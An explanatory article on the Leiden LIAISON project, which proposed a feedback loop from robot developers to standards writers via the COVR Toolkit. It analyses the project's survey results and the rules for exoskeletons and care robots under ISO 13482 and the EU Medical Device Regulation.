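# Eduard Fosch-Villaronga and the LIAISON project on robot safety rules

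## The project and the feedback process it proposed

LIAISON, short for "Liaising robot development and policymaking", was a research project on the safety rules for robots. It ran from December 2020 to August 2021 at eLaw, the Center for Law and Digital Technologies of Leiden University in the Netherlands. The legal scholar Eduard Fosch-Villaronga ran the project and wrote its reports with his Leiden colleague Hadassah Drukarch. People who build robots often have trouble finding out which safety rules apply to a new machine, and the rules they find may be out of date or better suited to a different machine. Developers learn a lot about where the rules fail by working through them. LIAISON was an attempt to collect that knowledge and pass it to the people who write the rules.

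The research question in Fosch-Villaronga and Drukarch's *D2.5 LIAISON Lessons learned and evaluation report* (2021) was whether policymakers could use compliance tools as a source of data, and whether this would make the governance of new robots less complex. These tools, usually online, help developers work out which rules apply and how to meet them.

LIAISON's money came from COVR, a larger project that the European Union funded from January 2018 to December 2021. COVR, in full "Being safe around collaborative and versatile robots in shared spaces", dealt with collaborative robots, or cobots, which work close to people. Five research institutes ran it, with the Danish Technological Institute as coordinator. The EU allows some of its projects to pass part of their grant on to outside groups, which it calls "financial support to third parties". COVR set aside over five million euros for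 this, to fund 60 experiments with more than 100 organisations from 14 countries, according to the *COVR* page of Fraunhofer IFF, the German institute among the five. LIAISON received one of these awards, as Drukarch, Calleja and Fosch-Villaronga (2023) explain in *An iterative regulatory process for robot governance*, the main paper on the project. According to CORDIS's *Being safe around collaborative and versatile robots in shared spaces*, the EU's summary of COVR, award holders were to try out COVR's products and send feedback to its partners and to standards developers. COVR's plan therefore already included some feedback to rule-writers, and LIAISON focused entirely on that feedback.

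Fosch-Villaronga had been working on the idea for some years. His Routledge author page lists a joint doctorate in law, science and technology (2017), a postdoc at the University of Twente on "iterative" ways of regulating robots, a year on cloud robotics at Queen Mary University of London, and a book on healthcare robots and the law. The model behind LIAISON comes from a 2018 paper he wrote with Michiel Heldeweg.

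### Laws, standards and the COVR Toolkit

A company that wants to sell a robot in the EU has to deal with binding laws and with standards, which are usually voluntary. EU product laws are either directives or regulations. A directive sets goals that each member state must write into its national law. The Machinery Directive (2006/42/EC), the main EU law on robot safety when LIAISON ran, is an example. A regulation, such as the Medical Device Regulation (EU 2017/745), applies directly, with the same text in every member state. A Machinery Regulation replaces the Machinery Directive from January 2027.

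A standard is a technical document from a private body such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) or the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). In *Robots, standards and the law*, Fosch Villaronga and Golia (2019) describe a trade-off between public law, which protects a broad range of interests but is often too abstract for an engineer to apply, and standards, which are concrete but tend to reflect the interests of industry. This is because companies have the technical knowledge and can afford to sit on committees year after year, while consumer groups mostly cannot. Fosch Villaronga and Golia also doubt that standards are voluntary in practice, since a company that ignores one may be shut out of a market, which can hurt it more than a legal penalty.

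A harmonised standard is a European standard whose reference the EU has published. A manufacturer that follows it gets a "presumption of conformity", meaning that the authorities presume the product meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The Machinery Directive, for example, lists essential health and safety requirements in general terms. A maker of personal care robots can rely on the presumption by following the harmonised standard for those robots, but a maker without a suitable standard has to use its own risk assessment to show that its product meets the requirements.

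Whether a robot fits a class therefore matters a great deal. In their survey of the field, *Validating Safety in Human–Robot Collaboration*, COVR researchers Valori, Scibilia, Fassi and colleagues (2021) describe three types of machine safety standards. Type A gives design principles for all machines, type B covers one aspect of safety or one kind of safeguard, and type C covers a particular class of machine and takes precedence over the other two. A robot that falls between classes lacks the most specific guidance and must rely on general guidance.

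To address this, COVR offered the COVR Toolkit, a free website. Aske Bach Lassen, who coordinated COVR at the Danish Technological Institute, said it was needed because companies do not know where to find information on robot safety. Visitors could filter by field of use and type of robot to get a list of directives, regulations and standards that might apply, with links to read or buy them. The site also offered case stories, guidance on risk assessment, and more than 20 "protocols", step-by-step instructions for measuring whether a robot meets safety requirements. In November 2021, the trade site Exoskeleton Report (2021) noted that makers of exoskeletons (powered or spring-loaded frames that a person wears) would find three certification case studies, links to five directives, and five test protocols there, including one for limiting torque and one for checking that the device's hinge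 lines up with the wearer's joint.

Information on the site flowed in one direction. In the 2021 conference version of their paper, Drukarch and colleagues object that tools of this kind sort robots into abstract categories from above and miss what developers could contribute. LIAISON proposed to add the return path, and took three standards as test cases:

- ISO 13482:2014 sets safety requirements for personal care robots, the category for non-medical robots that assist people, including some that people wear.
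- IEC 80601-2-78:2019 covers medical robots for rehabilitation, assessment, compensation or alleviation, such as a machine that moves a patient's limb in therapy.
- ISO 18497:2018 deals with the safety of highly automated farm machinery and tractors.

These standards had different legal weight. ISO 13482 was harmonised under the Machinery Directive, but Valori and colleagues list the rehabilitation standard as not harmonised, so following it in 2021 gave a manufacturer no presumption of conformity.

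### The 2018 model

When Fosch-Villaronga and Heldeweg wrote their paper, there were already several proposals for new bodies to keep law and technology in step. The scholars Gary Marchant and Wendell Wallach wanted "governance coordinating committees". The European Parliament had called in 2017 for a European agency for robotics and AI, and a 2018 bill in the US Senate would have set up a policy lab for emerging technology. In *"Regulation, I presume?" said the robot*, Fosch-Villaronga and Heldeweg (2018) thought a new agency alone risked being seriously ineffective. They found that there was no formal process of communication between developers and regulators. Without one, what a developer and an official learn from each other about one robot is lost before the next robot arrives.

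Their remedy pairs two assessments, one of the robot and one of the law. The pairing already appears in *HRI and the future of law* (2017), a two-page conference paper from Twente about a regulatory instrument that would develop together with the technology, with simulations and "living labs" as places to test it. The 2018 paper turned it into a cycle, which Fosch-Villaronga and Heldeweg drew as a diagram with sixteen numbered arrows. LIAISON's reports reprint the diagram with a note on each arrow. In order, the process runs like this:

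1. Someone sets out to develop a new robot, or a new use for an existing one. This starts a robot impact assessment (ROBIA in the diagram), in which the assessors take the existing law and check how the robot fits it.
2. The assessors report to the people behind the project, who decide whether to continue and in what form. Along the way they compile the legal obstacles: the barriers and constraints in the rules that keep the developers from going ahead.
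3. The decision and the findings go into a shared data repository, which also holds current information on the law. Later robot assessments draw on it.
4. The obstacles prompt the regulator to consider whether the law needs adjusting. It can do so on its own initiative or because someone has petitioned for it. If it thinks that a change may be due, it drafts a basic proposal.
5. The proposal goes through a regulatory impact assessment (REGIA), which sets out the pros and cons of the change. The report goes to the regulator for a decision and into the repository. It also goes straight to the people doing robot assessments, who can thus see what is under discussion before any law has changed.
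6. If the regulator decides in favour, the new law becomes part of the existing law, and the next robot assessment starts from there.

Fosch-Villaronga and Heldeweg describe the rules that result from the feedback process as temporary benchmarks, valid until a new robot reveals a problem with them.

The diagram contains two loops. The short one runs from developer to repository to the next developer, and it could be useful even if no law ever changed, provided that developers are willing to share. A company would have to record where its own product fits poorly with the law, in a place where officials and perhaps competitors can read it. The long loop runs through the regulator and depends on two decisions that nobody is obliged to make, first to draft a proposal and then to adopt it. The model gives the regulator better evidence, but no duty or deadline to act on it.

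### LIAISON's three steps

LIAISON shortened the cycle to a model that Drukarch and colleagues describe in three steps. First, a developer uses a compliance tool, in this case the COVR Toolkit. Second, researchers work with developers and other people concerned to extract knowledge from the tool. Third, the researchers share this knowledge with regulators who have agreed to take part, and who may change or reinterpret the rules. Any new text appears in the tool, and the next round begins. Drukarch and colleagues suggest that the European Commission's self-assessment list for trustworthy AI (ALTAI) could be used instead of the Toolkit.

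The three steps include neither of the two impact assessments. Developers look up the rules instead of assessing the robot, which is much easier for a small company, but a developer who only looks up rules is less likely to notice a danger that no rule covers. Regulators receive the data but have no set procedure for weighing a change. "Regulators" is also a wider group here than in the diagram. In the three test cases, members of standards committees have the power to change the text, and legislatures have no direct role.

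Drukarch and colleagues acknowledge that the team moved further from the design when carrying out the project. The Toolkit had no function for recording the problems its users ran into, so the team gathered this material itself through desk research, two surveys, workshops and meetings. It stored the survey answers in a shared data repository, a Google Sheets file. In April 2021, Fosch-Villaronga and Drukarch (2021) wrote in *D1.2 Report on usefulness of LIAISON* that policymakers would get access to it "in due time", and their closing report in August still described that access as a future step. The documents they prepared for officials and standards bodies were a leaflet and a set of recommendations, which they published as *D2.4 Policy brief for standard and policy makers* (Fosch-Villaronga and Drukarch, 2021). The project therefore tried out collecting and summarising feedback by hand,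 while a repository that regulators could consult themselves, with a compliance tool feeding it, remained a proposal.

### An illustration: the feeding robot

Drukarch and colleagues mention a feeding robot that does not fit existing categories because it combines a robotic wheelchair, an industrial arm and a feeding function. The project did not put this robot through its process, so the following only illustrates how the loop would work.

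Suppose a small company builds a feeding robot for people who cannot lift a spoon, using an arm it buys from a manufacturer. Under the Machinery Directive, an arm on its own is "partly completed machinery", so it does not carry the CE mark (the maker's declaration that a product meets EU law) for that directive. The arm's manufacturer only has to supply the safety information that the small company needs. The small company must show that the finished robot is safe.

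The company opens the Toolkit, filters for healthcare, and finds documents that each cover part of the machine, but it can't tell which one governs an arm that is mounted on a moving chair and brings a fork to someone's mouth. ISO 10218 covers industrial arms, but this arm will not be working in a factory. ISO 13482 covers robots that assist people for non-medical purposes. If the company states that its robot compensates for a disability, the Medical Device Regulation may apply, and a robot that counts as a medical device must also satisfy machinery law.

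Without a feedback process, the company would choose the most likely reading of the rules and carry on without passing its question to anyone. Under the LIAISON model, it would also file a report describing the machine, the rules it consulted, and what it could not settle, such as how much force the arm may exert when its task includes touching the user's face. One report would not prove much, but ten from different makers of similar machines would give a standards committee a reason to act and some idea of what to write. The committee might add the machine to the scope of a standard, or publish guidance on which document takes precedence. The fuller 2018 model would add a check at this point, for example on whether the change would burden makers of ordinary wheelchairs. The new text would then appear in the Toolkit, where later makers could find the answer.

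### How the model differs from a regulatory sandbox

Regulators can already learn from developers through regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised trials, often under adjusted rules, in which a company tests a new product while the authority watches. Drukarch and colleagues consider their model compatible with sandboxes and claim two differences. First, because the LIAISON model works through compliance tools, it can identify problems while a robot is still a concept or a design, whereas they associate sandboxes with the testing phase. It can also identify more kinds of problem, including confusing categories in a technical standard and ethical questions that may need no legal answer. Second, they want compliance tools to become places where developers and policymakers interact with each other and with academics, industry bodies and the wider community.

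The EU's AI Act was still a proposal when they made this comparison. Article 57 of the Act as adopted in 2024 (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) requires every member state to take part in at least one AI regulatory sandbox, its own or a joint one, and set 2 August 2026 as the deadline for having it in operation. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments that would add a sandbox at EU level. A company that enters a sandbox agrees a plan with the authority, then develops, trains, tests or validates its AI system under supervision for a limited time before the system goes on the market. The company stays liable for any harm it causes, but the authority may not fine it for breaches of the Act if it follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith. Afterwards the authority writes an exit report, which the company can use as evidence that it complies. National authorities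 must also report each year to the Commission's AI Office and the board of member state representatives on what they have learned, and recommend revisions to the Act where relevant.

These provisions remove much of the first difference. A company can enter an AI Act sandbox during development, and the lessons go back to the legislator by a fixed route, with a named recipient and a yearly date. The LIAISON model has neither a named recipient nor a yearly date. Its remaining advantage is breadth, because any developer can use a website, while a sandbox has room for a limited number of companies and the Act does not open it to robots without AI. The yearly reports also concern legislation, so they could easily miss a muddled definition in an ISO standard. The second difference was a hope for what compliance tools might become, since the 2021 Toolkit gave developers no way to respond.

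## What developers, standards writers and officials said

The LIAISON team asked people where the three standards fell short and whether the feedback process was a good idea. The team first read articles, web pages and product catalogues to list weaknesses in the standards. It then wrote two sets of surveys. One set covered how usable the standards were, whether their language and layout were clear, what was inconsistent or missing, and how to improve them. The other was a 14-question survey on the LIAISON model's usefulness and feasibility, whether people would accept it, and what worried them about it.

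In their April 2021 report, Fosch-Villaronga and Drukarch say officials warned them early on that few developers would answer their surveys. The team therefore worked with two European networks, DIH-HERO for healthcare robots and DIH-AgROBOfood for farm robots. Both are Digital Innovation Hubs, which the EU funds to help companies adopt new technology. The networks helped refine the surveys and sent them to their members, and the team also advertised them on social media and through COVR.

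The team put the same questions to a live audience at the European Robotics Forum, the yearly meeting of Europe's robotics community, held online in April 2021. Developers, officials, standards writers, academics, ethicists and representatives of interest groups took part. LIAISON's 80-minute session opened with a welcome and a 15-minute talk on the project's aims. The audience then spent 40 minutes answering questions through the polling software Mentimeter, and a discussion followed.

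Between January and March the team also held three online meetings, two with people from private standards organisations and one with the European Commission. Each was scheduled to last a little over an hour, with about twenty minutes for introductions and a presentation of LIAISON, fifteen for its usefulness and possible pitfalls, and the rest for cooperation and next steps.

### Is there a link, and is LIAISON worth pursuing?

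Fosch-Villaronga and Drukarch combined the survey answers with the live polls. They asked whether a link between robot development and rule-making was missing, and report these answers from 27 respondents:

- 28% said that there was no such link.
- 38% said that a link existed but was too complex.
- 21% said that it was too complex and also lacked openness.
- 7% said that it connected developers only with standards organisations.
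- 7% said that a link already existed, and had no complaint about it.

The three middle answers add up to the 66% that the project's publications quote for a link that exists but works badly. Nearly three quarters of the respondents said that a link existed, yet Fosch-Villaronga and Drukarch present the result in their policy brief as confirmation of a "missing link". The answers support a narrower claim, that the present link is hard to use. If the trouble is that it is complex and closed, it might be enough to make standards committees cheaper and easier to join, rather than build a new link. Fosch-Villaronga and Drukarch provide some support for this reading in the brief, where they note that taking part in standards work can be expensive, and that ISO and similar bodies welcome outsiders but do not seek them out, so that user groups, for example, receive no invitation.

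The team also asked whether LIAISON was worth pursuing. Of 22 respondents, 79% said yes, 13% said yes but that it was not necessary, and 8% said no because the current way of making rules already worked well. The wording of the options makes it hard to tell how much support this shows. In the April report, the option that 79% chose reads "Yes, currently there is no such a link", followed by the description of the link from the earlier question, where only 28% had said that no link existed. Many respondents probably read the option as a plain yes and ignored the rest, or the report may have copied the wording from the wrong question. The only "no" option also required people to approve of the current system, so a developer who disliked that system but doubted that LIAISON would improve it had no suitable answer.

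Neither the August 2021 policy brief nor the 2023 paper by Drukarch and colleagues includes the 79% figure, though both repeat the figures on the missing link.

A smaller group of 13 respondents saw a serious need for more cooperation between policymakers and standards institutes, among the large standards institutes, and between user groups and the people who write the rules.

### What respondents knew about the rules

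Of 33 respondents asked about their experience of standards, 77% had used one. A question about respondents' own situation drew 26 people, who could choose several statements. Of these, 70% said they used multiple standards for their devices, 45% had a robot that did not fit the standard's category, 40% did not know whether their robot was a medical device, and 10% did not know the difference between a standard and a regulation.

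According to the April report, answers to the last of these questions showed that all 15 respondents knew and understood the difference between standards and the law, yet about 33% were still confused about it. Fosch-Villaronga and Drukarch do not explain this contradiction, but perhaps one of the options combined a yes with an admission of doubt.

The LIAISON researchers conclude that developers lack legal understanding, and some of the evidence supports this. Staff of the two networks told them that smaller and younger companies often do not know which legal frameworks apply or how public rules differ from private ones. COVR researchers similarly write in *An online Toolkit for applications featuring collaborative robots across different domains* that a growing number of people who work with cobots have little or no experience of safety engineering.

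The two largest problems in the poll are less clearly failures of knowledge. A developer whose robot fits no category may understand the standard well but have found a gap in it. Someone who cannot tell whether a robot is a medical device may be facing a distinction that lawyers also find unclear. Only the 10% who could not tell a standard from a regulation, two or three people, plainly lacked basic legal knowledge. The respondents included ethicists and academics as well as developers, and some of those who had never used a standard may never have needed one. The published results on the model and on legal knowledge are not broken down by occupation, so they do not show whether developers and officials answered differently.

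### Do the percentages add up?

Several of the percentages do not match the number of respondents given with them. The last column of this table, which was calculated separately and is not from LIAISON, shows the respondent count closest to the stated one that could produce all the percentages for that question.

| Question | Respondents stated | Published result | Nearest number that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
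| Is a link missing? | 27 | 28%, 38%, 21%, 7%, 7% | 29 |
| Is LIAISON worth pursuing? | 22 | 79%, 13%, 8% | 24 |
| Have you used a standard? | 33 | 77% yes, 23% never | 31 or 35 |
| Which statements apply to you? | 26 | 70%, 45%, 40%, 10% | 20 |

A figure of 28% is impossible with 27 people, because seven people make 26% and eight make 30%. The percentages for all five options fit 29 people, which would mean 8, 11, 6, 2 and 2 answers. The percentages for the question on LIAISON's worth fit 24 people, with 19, 3 and 2 answers, and those for the list of statements fit 20 people. For the use of standards, 77% is also impossible with 33 people, because 25 people would be 76% and 26 would be 79%.

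The merging of two polling tools probably caused the mismatch. Fosch-Villaronga and Drukarch acknowledge that some questions had more respondents than others and that it is difficult to give a total. They do not say whether anyone answered both the survey and the live poll, which could easily have happened because they advertised both to the same networks. The discrepancies are small and do not reverse any result. But the 2023 paper repeats the figures on the missing link and on standards with the same respondent numbers, and readers can't work out the actual counts from them.

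The size of the sample is a bigger problem. If 19 people in a random sample of 24 had said yes, the true share could plausibly lie anywhere between about 60% and 91%. But this sample wasn't random, because people chose to fill in a survey about robot regulation or attend a session on it, and those interested in the subject are more likely to do either. In the live session, they voted after a talk by the model's designers. The designers also analysed the answers and judged their own project a success. The answers still have some value, because if several people can't tell whether their robot is a medical device, that is a problem for them whatever the percentage. But the answers can't be used to estimate how common such problems are among European robot makers, or how many would support LIAISON.

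### What the meetings added

The officials and standards writers were more cautious than the poll respondents. They agreed that policymakers, standards organisations, manufacturers and users were not well enough aligned, and thought LIAISON could help in some ways. But Fosch-Villaronga and Drukarch report that its exact usefulness and feasibility for standardisation were "difficult to express at such an early stage".

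Much of what participants found useful concerned the Toolkit rather than the feedback process. Manufacturers have to show that they comply with every standard that applies to a product, and each standard covers only part of the legal requirements, so a new manufacturer needs to know which ones apply. To help with this, participants in the meetings suggested a more specific version of the Toolkit, modelled on the "Regulatory Robot", an online guide from the US Consumer Product Safety Commission that takes a business through questions about its product to find the rules it has to follow.

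The most concrete interest came from a representative of the ISO working group on the safety of service robots, which was revising the standard on personal care robots. The representative thought a working relationship could be very useful. The group could tell LIAISON what standards writers needed, and LIAISON could tell the group where developers found gaps and inconsistencies. LIAISON's model calls for this kind of exchange, but the project's reports do not describe a lasting arrangement with the group.

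The two networks were enthusiastic. They called LIAISON highly relevant, offered to contribute, and raised the possibility of funding for this and similar work.

In the policy brief, Fosch-Villaronga and Drukarch go further than these conversations allow. They write that both developers and policymakers believe the model can significantly reduce the complexity of robot governance in the long term, but repeat in the same paragraph that its exact usefulness is hard to express. The April report had already concluded that LIAISON had "proven to be very useful". By then the project had a list of problems with the rules and a group of people who liked the idea. It had not measured whether compliance became any simpler for developers, or whether regulators made better decisions with LIAISON's data.

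### Surveys, workshops and the missing test of the Toolkit

Fosch-Villaronga and Drukarch call the response to their surveys "very limited", even though they thought the surveys were short and clear and had advertised them widely. They say this is because people in the field are busy, receive too many surveys, and see no value in filling them in.

The LIAISON team recommends workshops, where participants can hear each other's difficulties and build on them. The team found that people appreciated the format. Its policy brief advises policymakers to base their contact with developers on group discussion instead of surveys and consultations. LIAISON followed this advice itself and organised webinars for particular fields later in 2021.

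Group discussions are a sensible way to find out what the problems are. A developer who finds a definition confusing can explain why, and a standards writer in the room can ask what would help. Discussions are less useful for finding out how widespread a problem is, since few people attend and a confident speaker can influence the others.

It also creates a difficulty for the LIAISON model, in which developers were supposed to supply the data while using a compliance tool. The team collected developers' problems by hand, so it did not show that the Toolkit could generate any data. Reporting a problem on a website is also closer to filling in a survey than to joining a workshop, because a person does it alone and may never hear what became of the report. If developers ignored a short survey, they might well ignore a feedback form too.

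Developers might report problems more readily through the Toolkit than in a survey, which reaches them when they are busy with something else. Someone using the Toolkit already has a compliance problem to solve and might report it on the spot, especially if they got an answer. The Toolkit could also record some things without extra work for developers, such as searches that return no suitable standard. A trial version with a feedback button could have helped show whether either approach would work.

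### What was wrong with the Toolkit

Drukarch and colleagues criticise the Toolkit on several points, starting with its treatment of the law. The Toolkit did not distinguish between directives and regulations, or explain how standards relate to either. A new manufacturer could find a list of documents there and still not know which were binding. Some respondents had this confusion.

The website also covered only a few robot types and did not tailor its information to each of them. Drukarch and colleagues accept that there was a reason for this, since the site was not meant to give legal advice and its operators may have wanted to avoid liability for it. That limits their own proposal too, because the more specific a website's guidance is about which laws apply to a company's robot, the more harm a wrong answer does.

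They also object that information flows only one way, and point out that someone would have to keep the site up to date. Fosch-Villaronga and Drukarch (2021), in *MS2 COVR presentation on results and achievements*, turned these criticisms into three recommendations for an update: clarify which legal framework applies, give personalised advice instead of abstract information, and replace the one-way site with a platform where developers, policymakers and others can communicate, which LIAISON needed to work as designed.

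### What happened to the Toolkit and the repository

LIAISON ended in August 2021 and COVR in December, which left little time to rebuild the site. The site Exoskeleton Report described in November still focused on EU standards and good practice, with suggestions for test equipment and a section for publications.

COVR made some plans for the period after its funding ended. Its results listed on CORDIS include a final version of the Toolkit, a report on how well the arrangements for updating and maintaining it had worked, and a business plan with funding options. They also include a moderated LinkedIn group for discussion and practical suggestions, but the group's description does not mention passing users' problems on to regulators. None of the listed summaries mentions a feedback function in the Toolkit.

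StandICT.eu, a European site on standards, also lists COVR's test protocols. One of them came from CobotSense, another COVR-funded project. That protocol uses a high-speed camera to check whether a control system slows a cobot in time to keep a safe distance from its operator.

In August 2026, Fraunhofer IFF's *Research and Development in Robotic Systems* still linked to the Toolkit's website, but a link is poor evidence that anyone maintains the site. If nobody had updated the Toolkit since COVR ended, it would be missing both the Machinery Regulation of 2023 and the AI Act of 2024.

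The shared data repository seems to have stayed with the researchers. In 2023, Drukarch and colleagues still wrote only that the knowledge in it "could be helpful to policymakers" over time. They had used it to write recommendations, so officials received the team's summary rather than the developers' answers. According to the April 2021 report, the university would give only the project's researchers access to the research data and would keep it on the server for a limited time after the project. These precautions are normal for survey data but do not suit a repository that regulators and later developers are supposed to consult for years.

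### How Fosch-Villaronga took the idea further

According to his research group's LIAISON page, Fosch-Villaronga's part in LIAISON and COVR led him to contribute to CWA 17835:2022, which gives guidelines for developing and using safety tests in human-robot collaboration. The document is a workshop agreement of the European Committee for Standardization (CEN). Interested parties can produce a workshop agreement faster than a full European standard, but it has less authority. Taking part in the drafting himself was an older and more direct route into standards work than the one LIAISON proposed.

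His research moved from compliance websites to test facilities. In *Harnessing robot experimentation to optimize the regulatory framing of emerging robot technologies* (2022), Calleja, Drukarch and Fosch-Villaronga presented PROPELLING, a sister project on whether robot testbeds could supply regulators with evidence. Its example was the personal care robot standard as it applies to leg exoskeletons. A testbed might show, for instance, when an abrupt protective stop puts the wearer at risk of falling. SAFE and SOUND, a five-year project at Leiden funded by the European Research Council, began in 2023 and aims to connect policymaking with data from robot testing zones.

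Testbeds avoid LIAISON's worst practical problem because measurements do not depend on busy developers answering a survey. They also produce evidence that a standards committee can use to set a limit value. But a testbed needs at least a prototype robot, so it cannot catch problems at the design stage, as the compliance tool might. It also does little to help a developer who does not know which law applies.

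## Gaps in the rules for care and rehabilitation robots

### Personal care robot or medical device?

In 2021, a robot that helped people move could fall under ISO 13482, which called wearable personal care robots "physical assistant robots", or under the rehabilitation standard IEC 80601-2-78. Each standard excluded the robots that the other covered, so a developer had to know whether a robot was for personal care or rehabilitation before applying either one.

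According to Drukarch and colleagues, one developer who answered LIAISON's survey worked with exoskeletons in the physical assistant category and was unsure whether she should also follow the Medical Device Regulation (MDR). Other respondents had the same doubt, and workshop participants who had used ISO 13482 said that public and private documents classified their robots differently.

The answer to her question depends mostly on what she says the exoskeleton is for. The MDR defines a medical device by its intended purpose, which the manufacturer sets out in the label, the instructions and the advertising. Treating a disease is a medical purpose, and so is compensating for an injury or disability. Suppose that her device supports the hips and knees:

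- If she sells it to warehouse workers to make lifting less tiring, it has no medical purpose. Machinery law applies, and following ISO 13482 gives her a presumption of conformity.
- If she sells it to people with spinal cord injuries so that they can walk, it compensates for a disability. The MDR applies, and the device is outside ISO 13482.
- If she sells the same device for both uses, the MDR applies because one of the purposes is medical, and she still has to make it safe for the warehouse.

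An exoskeleton for older people with weakened legs is harder to classify. "Helps you climb stairs" describes a convenience, while "makes up for lost mobility" sounds like compensation for a disability, even though the motors and the risk of a fall are the same in both cases.

Fosch-Villaronga had written about this boundary before LIAISON. The project's survey and workshop added evidence that developers struggled with it. Fosch-Villaronga and Drukarch partly blame ISO 13482, which was supposed to clarify the field but created a category between service robots and medical devices. In their policy brief, they ask how much room the standard will leave for robots on the boundary.

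A 2024 draft of the standard's second edition, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, still excludes "robots as medical devices". But it also applies to robots with several intended uses if one of those uses is within its scope. The exoskeleton for both warehouse and clinic would therefore seem to be covered for its warehouse use. The draft doesn't resolve the stairs example, where the difficulty is deciding whether the single use is medical.

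National standards bodies voted on that draft between August and November 2024. ISO registered a final draft for approval in July 2025 and still listed it as awaiting approval in June 2026. The new edition does not seem to have been published since then, so the 2014 text remains in force.

### Article 1(3) and the contact lenses

LIAISON's publications refer developers of mixed-purpose robots to Article 1(3) of the MDR, which requires a device with both a medical and a non-medical purpose to meet the requirements for devices with a medical purpose as well as those for devices without one. Drukarch and colleagues explain this with the example of coloured contact lenses worn only for looks, which used to count as cosmetics although they posed the same risks to the eye as lenses that correct vision.

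The comparison is a good one, but it relies on more of the MDR than Article 1(3). Article 1(2) extends the Regulation to certain products without a medical purpose, which are listed in Annex XVI and include cosmetic contact lenses, skin fillers and liposuction equipment. The requirements for devices without a medical purpose in Article 1(3) are the requirements for these products. The annex as adopted does not mention exoskeletons, so a purely non-medical exoskeleton stays outside the MDR, even if it is mechanically identical to a medical one.

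The EU has solved this problem for lenses but not for robots. Article 1(5) of the MDR lets the European Commission extend the solution by adding a group of products to the annex if they resemble medical devices in their characteristics and risks. Adding exoskeletons would subject similar risks to the same rules, but it would also put makers of simple lifting aids through medical device procedures.

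### What a wrong classification costs

A manufacturer who wrongly treats a medical exoskeleton as a personal care robot skips the clinical evaluation required by the MDR, and perhaps also the check by a notified body (an independent organisation that certifies products). Drukarch and colleagues warn that such a manufacturer could face sanctions and further liability. A small company that makes the opposite mistake may pay for clinical evidence and certification that its product does not need.

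Users are at risk if the developer chooses the wrong safeguards. Stopping the motors at once after a fault is sensible if the wearer is a healthy worker who can stand unaided, but a wearer with paralysed legs might fall. Drukarch and colleagues mention risky or harmful situations in general terms, based on Fosch-Villaronga's earlier work. They do not report any injury or penalty that resulted from a wrong classification.

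An EU reform may make the medical route less burdensome. The Commission published the proposal, COM(2025) 1023, on 16 December 2025. Trevino, in *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform* (2026), lists the changes that have received the most attention: looser classification rules for certain devices, an end to fixed five-year recertification, special pathways for breakthrough devices, and more predictable timelines at notified bodies. The classification rules set the risk class of a product that is already a medical device, so loosening them would not help the exoskeleton developer determine whether her product is one. The European Parliament's health committee had adopted its position by early December 2026, according to Pharmazeutische Zeitung's *EU plant einfachere Zulassung von Medizinprodukten*, but the proposal was not yet law.

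### "Personal care" without a definition

Some developers found ISO 13482 easy to follow and valuable as it was, while others wanted better guidance and more concrete examples. Respondents called the wording moderately or very clear, but saw room for improvement in the safety requirements and protective measures, the requirements for safety-related control systems, and the part on verification and validation.

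Drukarch and colleagues attribute the finding that "personal care" lacked a definition to the project's method in general, and don't say how many respondents raised it. The standard did describe the robots it covered, which euRobotics' *ISO standardisation newsletter* (2017) summarises as earthbound robots that interact directly with people and contribute directly to their well-being, such as mobile servants, person carriers and physical assistants. But well-being is broad, and a machine that helps a stroke patient walk surely contributes to it. The description relied on the exclusion of medical devices to keep such machines out, so developers still had to decide whether their robot was a medical device, which they could not do.

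The revision drops the term and instead refers to service robots in its title and to "personal service" and "professional service" applications in its scope. Developers will no longer need to decide what counts as care, but they will still need to decide whether a robot is a medical device.

The draft also removes the clauses on person carriers and gives wearable robots their own chapter, which covers exoskeleton hazards such as assistance that pushes a joint beyond its range of motion, movements not synchronised with the wearer's, and accidents while putting the device on or taking it off. ISO does not attribute any of the main changes to LIAISON, and its working group was already revising the standard when it met the project team.

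### Wrong decisions and "unacceptable risk"

ISO 13482 requires that a robot's wrong decisions and incorrect actions "do not cause an unacceptable risk of harm". It lets designers achieve this by making decisions more reliable or by limiting the effect of wrong ones. For example, if a household robot that fetches drinks might confuse water with cleaning fluid, its maker could improve how it recognizes bottles or restrict it to one shelf where nobody keeps chemicals.

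Fosch-Villaronga and Drukarch object that the standard gives no criteria for deciding when a risk is acceptable. They base this on their own reading of the text and do not cite a respondent who had trouble with the clause. For the drinks robot, the missing criterion would be how often it may pick the wrong bottle, such as once in ten thousand trips, once in a million, or never.

The standard's approach can be defended in part. The euRobotics newsletter describes the instructions on incorrect autonomous decisions as unique in machinery safety, and says that ISO's working group added them because these robots are highly autonomous and work right next to people. Machinery standards commonly leave manufacturers to judge risk by considering how likely a harm is and how serious it would be. A single error rate for every robot would make little sense, because dropping a person is far more serious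 than dropping a cushion. In 2019, ISO also issued guidance on applying the standard, which LIAISON's account of the gap does not discuss. The guidance includes worked risk assessments and advice on autonomous functions, and is meant for readers with little experience of safety assessment.

A company that has to set its own threshold has a commercial reason to set it low, and two companies with similar robots may set different ones. Worked examples help more than a definition would, as long as they include a robot like the company's own.

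The 2024 draft keeps a section on autonomous decisions, which covers safe design, safeguards, information for users and testing. It still relies on the disputed phrase, for instance when it defines a hazardous force as one that creates an "unacceptable risk". Manufacturers will rate severity, probability and the chance of avoiding harm to work out how well a safety-related control system must perform, but they must still decide for themselves how much risk people should bear.

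### Automated decisions under data protection law

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing, if those decisions have legal effects or affect them in a similarly significant way. The usual examples are automatically refusing someone credit or rejecting a job application that no person has read. Exceptions include decisions made with the person's explicit consent.

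Drukarch and colleagues ask whether a developer has to combine this article with the safety provisions of ISO 13482. They think the GDPR's drafters had computer systems in mind and largely disregarded machines that act physically. This point again comes from reading the law, and no respondent is on record as having met the problem.

Article 22 probably does not matter for most of what a care robot does. Steering round a chair, for example, has no legal effect and hardly affects anyone. But if a robot used data about a person with dementia to decide that he may not leave his room tonight, the decision would affect him significantly. An engineer would also regard it as a safety function. Under ISO 13482, the engineer would ask whether the decision is reliable and what happens if it is wrong, whereas under Article 22 the first question is whether a machine may make the decision alone.

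The revised standard adds requirements on cybersecurity and data privacy, which the 2024 draft divides into measures for protecting data and for controlling access to the robot. Protecting data does not determine who may make decisions, so a developer would still have to work out separately how Article 22 applies.

### Children, older people and pregnant women

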